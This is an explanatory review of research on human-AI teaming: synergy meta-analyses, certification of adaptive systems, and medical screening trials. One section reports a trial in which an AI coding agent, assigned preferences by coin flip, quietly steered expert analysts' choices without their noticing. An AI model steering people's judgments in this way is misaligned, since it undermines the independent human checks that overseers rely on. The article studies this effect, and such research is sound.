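Johnson and colleagues tried their method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose to a tap. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with a delay of at least half a second on the connection. The rules rewarded teams for sending little data, to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for sending more so that the operator and robot could work closely together. It won with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

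The hose task shows what the method changed. The engineers first automated the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed because the robot could not check its grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. Letting the operator approve each step was not enough, because any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could preview the next movement and then change, repeat or skip it.

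Over the five hose runs, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences, and only half ran without the operator stepping in. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the operator and robot recovered every time. The operator gave 99 per cent of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The team had also kept the older method of moving single joints, and would have failed three of the five runs without it.

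The contest is encouraging evidence for designing around interdependence, but it was not a controlled experiment. The teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. Johnson's team could also retry a failed grasp, whereas an air traffic controller may not have time for a second attempt. The robot did not learn its operator's habits, so the pair was interdependent but not symbiotic. Engineers still use the approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites it as the direct motivation for the screens its operators use to supervise a real robot.

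Researchers have also tested "synthetic teammates", AI systems that take one seat in a simulated drone crew. In the version Hughes and Habli describe, an AI navigator works with a human pilot and a human photographer to take pictures of targets. Each needs information from the others, and a good crew member offers it before anyone asks. The National Academies report that in a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues, the AI did this less than human teammates. Over time the people also became less forthcoming, and the team's coordination suffered.

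People in that study adapted to their AI teammate by picking up its worst habit. A test that measured only whether the partners had changed in response to each other would have counted this as a success. The equivalent in a control room would be a controller who stops telling colleagues about bad weather because she has spent months working with a tool that never prompts her for that information.

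### Five kinds of team under one name

Hughes and Habli show why it is risky to generalise from any one of these studies. They searched three databases for experiments on "human-AI teams" and found 53 papers reporting 54 studies. They sorted the studies by how the members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. Five types accounted for 42 of the 54 studies.

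| Type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI advises, then one person decides | Labelling photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work at once | Simulated drone crew |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI, and they go back and forth | Preparing orders in a cooking game |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the same role and the lead | Scoring goals in a car-football game |
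| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the same role and the lead | Answering quiz questions |

The first and fourth types have almost nothing in common except the name. A finding about how partners share the lead in a football game is of little use for understanding a radiologist who makes every final decision. Averages across all 54 studies would hide these differences. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), which compares simulators for this kind of research, likewise treats degree of interdependence as probably the most important difference between them.

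The sample also includes little high-reliability work. In 20 papers the team's goal was to win a game, and only seven concerned aviation, military or space tasks. Players who lose a game can start another, so they have less reason to check their partner's work or plan for its failure.

Many of the studies do not meet the usual definition of a human-AI team, which requires unique, complementary abilities and an AI that acts as a team member. Hughes and Habli calculate that applying it strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. These are the 18 studies of AI assistants, which are hard to tell apart from tools, and the seven studies of the last two types, in which the person and the AI do the same job. The exact numbers are uncertain because one researcher did the coding and the search covered only the phrase "human-AI team". It could have missed studies of "human-autonomy teams", a common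 name for the same idea in military research.

### Tool or teammate?

Tong traces the dispute over the word "teammate" to the early 1960s. Licklider hoped to think with a computer as people think with a colleague. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed improving human thinking through a system of tools, methods and training, all under the person's control. Shneiderman, who prefers the word "supertool", is in Engelbart's tradition.

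He argues that the word "teammate" not only misleads users but also blurs who is responsible. Suppose the separation tool turns one airliner towards another. If accident investigators wrote that the controller's teammate had made a mistake, readers might overlook the managers who bought the tool and the engineers who tested it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a related complaint, that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people.

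The National Academies committee replies that members of a team need not be equal. It assumes a person is in charge and rejects the idea that calling an AI a teammate gives it the same authority or responsibility as a human. The committee also argues that more capable systems need more coordination, so the word "teammate" draws designers' attention to a real problem. Johnson and Vera (2019), quoted in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023), made a similar case. They saw teaming as a guide to which abilities engineers should build, since a machine does not become good at teamwork just by becoming good at its task.

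Shneiderman argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, and he wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. A supertool built this way would be observable and directable without being called a colleague.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the design and differ most over soft interdependence. A separation tool that decides when to interrupt a busy controller needs a model of what the controller is about to do, whereas a camera needs no such model of its owner. Thinking in terms of a team helps here because it reminds engineers to design for warnings, handovers and mutual expectations. It is much less helpful in a contract, a training course or an accident report, where "teammate" could suggest that the software is partly responsible.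 An organisation can adopt the coordination requirements and still call the product a tool. Neither side has strong evidence about the word itself, which would require comparing similar systems, some designed as tools and others as teammates.

### How can anyone certify a team that keeps changing?

Safety tests normally apply to a fixed system. A National Academies committee reports that in the US military, engineers usually test a technology during development and users then test it in operation. The committee considers this sequence reasonable for software that always behaves the same way, but unsustainable for systems containing AI, because developers keep updating them and small changes can have unexpected effects. It recommends testing with users before every update, especially one that changes what users see or how the system behaves.

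Symbiotic teaming makes the problem worse because each pair becomes a slightly different system. Suppose the separation tool handles 100,000 conflicts in a year without a dangerous error. By the same 3/*n* rule as for collision-free flights, a single fixed tool with this record could still have a failure rate of up to 0.003 per cent. If the tool has adapted separately to 200 controllers, each pair has handled only 500 conflicts, and its failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent. If each version also changes every month, it handles about 42 conflicts, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. To pool the records, the provider would have to assume that all the versions are equally safe, which is what it needs to show.

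People change the system as well, even when the software stays the same. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates this with an invented AI that recommends a landing order for aircraft. The scenario is based on a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft's crew declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land the aircraft sooner.

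Larwood and colleagues' method maps how the person and the AI each observe, interpret, decide and act, and marks every point where information passes between them. The analyst then asks how each exchange could fail, and traces the causes and effects. For example, the AI might recommend an order that the controller cannot understand in time, perhaps because small changes in the data keep reshuffling the list. After a few such cases, she may start to ignore the AI altogether or follow it without understanding. Either way, the pair now works differently from the one the provider tested. The researchers suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in which recommendations controllers accept. They have not shown that their method finds more hazards than existing ones, but an analyst can apply it before anyone builds the system.

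Certification would be easier if only some parts of the tool could adapt. The provider could let the tool learn when to show a suggestion and how much detail a controller likes, within tested limits, while keeping the minimum distances and the rules for choosing a clearance fixed. Klein and colleagues describe a similar approach in which people set explicit bounds on a machine's behaviour and can change them without rewriting its code. Timing needs firm limits too, because a suggestion that arrives too late is as dangerous as a bad one. The provider would release any larger change as a new version, after testing it with controllers.

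The controller can't be held constant in the same way, because she will go on learning and may come to check less or lose skills she seldom uses. The provider would therefore need to retest the pair at intervals, for instance with planted errors in a simulator, even if the software had not changed. These precautions sacrifice some of the benefit of adaptation so that someone can vouch for the system.

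### Does any working system qualify?

No deployed system in high-reliability work has been shown to meet the full definition of symbiotic teaming. The European aviation regulator has a category for human-AI teaming, but a system could qualify without the person and the AI adapting to each other over months. AI has improved a great deal since 2022, when the National Academies judged that it fell well short of an effective teammate. Current models can explain a plan or discuss a change of goal in ordinary language, which earlier automation could not. Showing that a system meets the definition would also take evidence of how a particular person and AI work together over time, and few experiments so far have examined this.

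The Mars rover planners and MAPGEN came close to being a symbiotic team in some respects. They depended on each other every day for years, and the planners changed how they built plans so that they could understand and defend them. But the humans did almost all of the adapting, because MAPGEN kept following the rules that engineers had given it.

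## Do people and AI together perform better than either alone?

Researchers have rarely tested symbiotic teams, but they have run hundreds of experiments on simpler pairings of people and AI. What the results show depends on the comparison. Augmentation means that the person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If *T* is the score of the two together, *H* the person's score alone and *A* the AI's score alone, then

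augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − the larger of *H* and *A*

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Participants looked for fake hotel reviews in one task and identified birds in photographs in another.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
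|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A travel website could truthfully report that AI made its staff 14 points more accurate at judging reviews, even though the AI would have been more accurate on its own.

The right baseline depends on what the organisation could do instead of pairing a person with AI. If the law or a safety rule forbids the AI from deciding alone, the alternative is a person working without it, so augmentation is the useful measure. If the AI could do the job alone, synergy is the useful measure, because a pair without it performs no better than one of its members would alone.

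### Knowing whose answer to trust

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They did not test this explanation, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, exactly one of the two would be right on about 48 per cent of the reviews and 36 per cent of the bird photographs. To reach the scores in the table, participants would have had to choose correctly on about 60 per cent of those reviews and 86 per cent of those photographs. They would have done better on the reviews by always siding with the AI, which would have been right on 69 per cent of those reviews.

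*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the benefit of AI help as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using that information badly. An accurate AI may therefore help little if its information mostly duplicates what the person already knows, and it can do harm if the penalty exceeds the gain.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which provided 370 effect sizes. To compare tasks with different scoring, they expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

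People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people working without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall varied greatly with the circumstances.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
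|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Parts of the task divided in advance | +0.22 (could be chance) |

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The contrast between the second and third rows was much stronger, but it is a correlation across different experiments, so the tasks at which people beat the AI may also differ in other ways that make working together easier.

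In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis therefore mainly tests one form of human-in-the-loop work, in which both the AI and the person judge the whole case. It provides little evidence about mixed-initiative work or symbiotic teaming. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and they produced four of the 370 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out any task that either people or AI could not attempt alone, which excludes some of the tasks where there is most reason to work together.

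Even when a person and an AI both judge the whole case, it matters whether the person sees the AI's answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with the design described earlier for X-rays, in which the person and the AI judge independently and a second person settles disagreements. The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. The paper's explanation is that people could not tell good advice from bad well enough. The comparison somewhat favours the independent method because only that method adds a second person for disputed cases.

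### Results with generative AI

The systems in the 2024 analysis are now old, and most were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the 2022–23 studies alone. This hinted early on that the shortfall might be disappearing, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again when they examined only experiments with generative AI.

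By 26 October 2026, this second analysis contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, close to the earlier figure. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone, so in the other 88 per cent nobody could tell whether it would have done better without the person. The researchers included only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

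The 2026 analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and features such as task type and division of labour often occur together.

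AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted their data for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI auditor using a different developer's model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

### Conversation and one-way advice

One large experiment did find synergy even when the AI was stronger than the people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, got 39 per cent.

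Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised it by about 16 points, even though Llama alone performed worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. They may have used the conversation to test an idea or find a mistake.

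Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data from 1,621 people who received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. These pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whose answer to choose.

This suggests that the weak results for AI advice may come partly from the format of the advice, and that a reviewer who can question the AI has a better chance of catching its errors. But the two datasets involved different tasks, models and people, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a model that answered nearly every question correctly would leave people much less to add.

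Some people were consistently better than others at working with AI, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it. The researchers found no sign of the complicated interactions they would expect if each side were adapting to the other. They suggest that the people adapted to the AI but it did not adapt to them, as happened with MAPGEN and the Mars rover planners.

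### When experts adopt the AI's preference

Accuracy tests cannot cover decisions with more than one reasonable answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied such decisions in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

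The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. One was whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know about the coin flip.

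On the four analytical choices, participants followed the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

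The trial measured how the agent influenced analysts' choices, not whether it led them into error. Both options were defensible, so a busy analyst could reasonably accept the agent's suggestion. The analysts also seem to have done better work with its help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 6 per cent of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without.

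The same tool can therefore improve a person's work and make her a less independent check on the tool. If ten experts at ten hospitals reviewed a protocol with the same AI model, their agreement might reflect the model's preference rather than ten independent judgments. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. According to IT之家, neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence.

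The trial was small, and *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article from KIberblick, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 86 per cent against 50. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in most of the accuracy experiments.

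### What changes as AI gets stronger?

If the pattern from 2024 holds, stronger AI will make synergy harder to achieve when a person has the final say. The table below uses the bird task to show why. It pairs a person who is 81 per cent accurate with increasingly accurate AIs, again assuming independent errors. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| AI alone | Disputed cases | Share she must settle correctly to beat the better of the two | Largest possible gain |
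|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 36% | 61% | 13.9 points |
| 81% | 31% | 50% | 15.4 points |
| 90% | 25% | 68% | 8.1 points |
| 97% | 21% | 88% | 2.4 points |
| 99% | 20% | 96% | 0.8 points |

A person and an AI have the most to gain from working together when they are equally accurate. With the 99 per cent AI, she would have to choose correctly in more than 96 per cent of disputes to beat the AI alone, and even perfect choices would add less than one percentage point. If the same cases are hard for both of them, she can add even less. Likewise, in the review-error formula, a better tool leaves fewer errors to correct.

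Nobody chooses perfectly in practice, so the pair also needs good signs of when each is likely to be wrong. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the gap in their accuracy is below a certain limit. That limit depends on how closely the person's confidence follows the AI's.

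Li and Steyvers studied how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They combined people's labels for distorted photographs with those of 20 versions of image-recognition software, using a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. A less accurate partner could produce a better combined result if its confidence was a better guide to its errors. A buyer who compares AI tools only by accuracy could therefore pick the worse partner. But a statistical rule made the choices in this study, and a person might use the same confidence scores less well.

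*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when AI is better than people at a decision whose result can be checked, adding a person has repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. It cites a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians who used it.

A person who performs worse than an AI on average may still be better at parts of the job. For example, an air traffic controller may forecast flight paths less accurately than the separation tool but be the only one who has heard a pilot report turbulence. Having her handle pilot reports, instead of giving her the final say over every forecast, would use her advantage without adding her forecasting errors.

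Software developers already divide work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The study did not include Claude working alone, so it cannot show whether people and Claude did better together than either would have alone. Any such division needs regular testing, because the next model may be better at the parts people kept.

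### Average accuracy and rare disasters

In high-reliability work, the most accurate arrangement may not be the safest. A referee raised this objection to an early draft of the 2024 analysis, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about unusual cases, and that average performance does not show how much people help in those cases. The published paper includes the caveat that involving people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

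For example, an AI might make 100 errors in 10,000 cases, five of them catastrophic. With a reviewer, the total might rise to 150 but include only one catastrophe. Accuracy would fall from 99 to 98.5 per cent, so the reviewer would look like a failure in a standard experiment. But if each catastrophe did as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the reviewer would have cut total harm by more than half, from 595 units to 249.

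Most of these experiments were too small to show whether real reviewers do this. Some studies in the 2024 analysis tested people on as few as 15 images, and others on as many as 500. A fault that affects one image in 1,000 has only a 39 per cent chance of appearing in a set of 500. A reviewer could also overrule a correct warning, as with the X-rays.

The results may also not apply to professionals. Some participants were doctors, but many were students or crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so the averages may understate what professionals gain. Few laboratory tasks reproduce professionals' training, colleagues and responsibility for the outcome.

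A hospital or control room could get a more useful answer by testing its staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. It would need to include many more severe cases than occur naturally and score them separately, because an overall average would hide the results on those cases.

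## What have trials in medicine found?

Medicine has the best field evidence on people working with AI, because doctors see many similar cases and researchers can follow what happens to the patients. For example, a breast-screening programme X-rays tens of thousands of women, and their later diagnoses show which cancers the X-ray readers missed. Air traffic control has no equivalent because collisions almost never happen. Most medical AI trials test human-in-the-loop work, but researchers in Kenya have tested an AI that interrupts clinicians without being asked.

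### The MASAI trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

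*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

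The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers. The result met that standard because the confidence interval's upper limit was an 18 per cent increase. But the confidence interval also includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. In groups of about 53,000, the two rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 women, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

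Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (sensitivity). In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women who did not have cancer (specificity). Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

The higher sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The panel gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found, when they were larger. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive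 and had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial shows that one or two radiologists with AI can match or beat two without it. It cannot show synergy, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

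### Other ways to add AI to screening

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, describes three ways of adding AI to double reading. The AI can act as an independent second reader, determine how many people read each scan, or mark the images while people make every decision. The MASAI trial combined the last two, so its results do not show how much each contributed.

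PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, used a different combination. The AI tagged 57 per cent of scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, which stayed hidden while the radiologist made her own reading. If she called one of these scans clear, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent, with no increase in the rate at which radiologists recalled women for further tests. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38 per cent of those recalls found cancer, compared with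 about 15 per cent in ordinary reading. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among scans in the AI group that the AI had tagged "normal".

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so cancer was more common in the scans read without AI. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. More than half of the extra detections were in-situ cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

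Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, with 15 per cent fewer recalls. A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a similar approach in practice. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the AI labelled low-risk scans as normal with no human in the loop, and two people read each of the others with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women. According to a summary on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, so the trial failed its non-inferiority test for recalls.

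In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, an AI selected women who might need a different test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers identified women whose mammograms radiologists had called clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9 per cent, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower in women who had the MRI. Both groups had high AI scores, so the trial measured the benefit of MRI for such women, not whether AI selects them better than another method would. But it does suggest that when a radiologist and an AI disagree, it is useful for doctors to collect new evidence instead of looking at the same image again.

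A result from one programme may not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI working alone and found that in a new setting, the chance that the AI would score a random cancer above a random healthy scan could plausibly range from 73 to 96 per cent. When researchers ran Google's system on live scans at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In November 2026, England launched a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

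### Good advice rejected, bad advice accepted

An AI that finds more cancers helps only if the people making the final decision trust its findings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres. They replaced the second human reader with Google's AI and had pairs of experienced readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. They could check whether the AI had spotted cancers early because they knew the women's outcomes over the next 39 months.

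Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of the later interval cancers, about twice the 15.4 per cent that two human readers had flagged. The arbitrators dismissed most of these warnings, which reduced the figures to 8.8 and 5.9 per cent respectively.

The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical of the AI, because most of the scans it flagged were of healthy women. By the study's figures, arbitration in the AI group spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but it also dismissed about 117 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged. The AI had flagged 93 of the women whose cancers the arbitrators dismissed. In 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there would have found nothing. It marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24.

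Overall, the AI arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers. It needed 46 per cent fewer initial readings but 53 per cent more arbitrations, so some of the work moved to the hardest cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found a similar problem with chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent although both were based partly on the same image.

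Radiologists can also trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

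The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the AI's suggestion before they had formed a view. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made her own reading, which Eisemann and colleagues argue limits automation bias. This delay protects her from a false alarm better than from a false reassurance, because the "normal" tag was visible from the start. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans with the tag and 67 seconds on scans without it. The time saved is useful if the tag is right, but it leaves less time to notice an error.

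### Language models and doctors' reasoning

Doctors can discuss a whole case with a language model, which they can't do with a tool that only marks areas on an X-ray. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid, found no clear benefit. Fifty doctors were given written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

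Later trials found larger gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care rather than on diagnosis. Doctors who used GPT-4 took longer than those who didn't but scored 6.5 percentage points higher, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Their chatbot analysed each case independently, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could have been due to chance, so the trial does not show whether doctors should give their own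 analysis before seeing the AI's.

Both later trials therefore found augmentation without synergy, and even the augmentation depends on the advice being right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other half, although all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

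All of these trials used written cases. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine, and may be too busy to consult an AI.

### An AI that speaks up unasked

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had to click a button to get feedback from the first version of its tool, AI Consult. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Most of them are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a year's internship. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that checks the record in the background.

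Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult reviews the visit so far. A green tick means the review raised no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her with a serious concern, which she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged. The three colours resemble the options Horvitz described for a computer assistant, which were to stay silent, ask or act, except that AI Consult itself never acts on the patient.

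AI Consult is a limited case of mixed initiative. The clinician leads the visit and the AI decides when to interrupt, but the AI can never take over a decision. It would therefore fail the stricter test for mixed initiative, which requires that responsibility can pass between the two. The clinician remains in the loop for treatment, and the AI checks the clinician, which reverses the usual order of review.

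The timing of the check was crucial. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Slow responses caused similar problems in live use until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had AI, rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 per cent of visits with AI and 35 per cent without, and treatment errors in about 49 and 57 per cent. An AI reviewer would have far fewer mistakes to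 catch in work where people seldom make them. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

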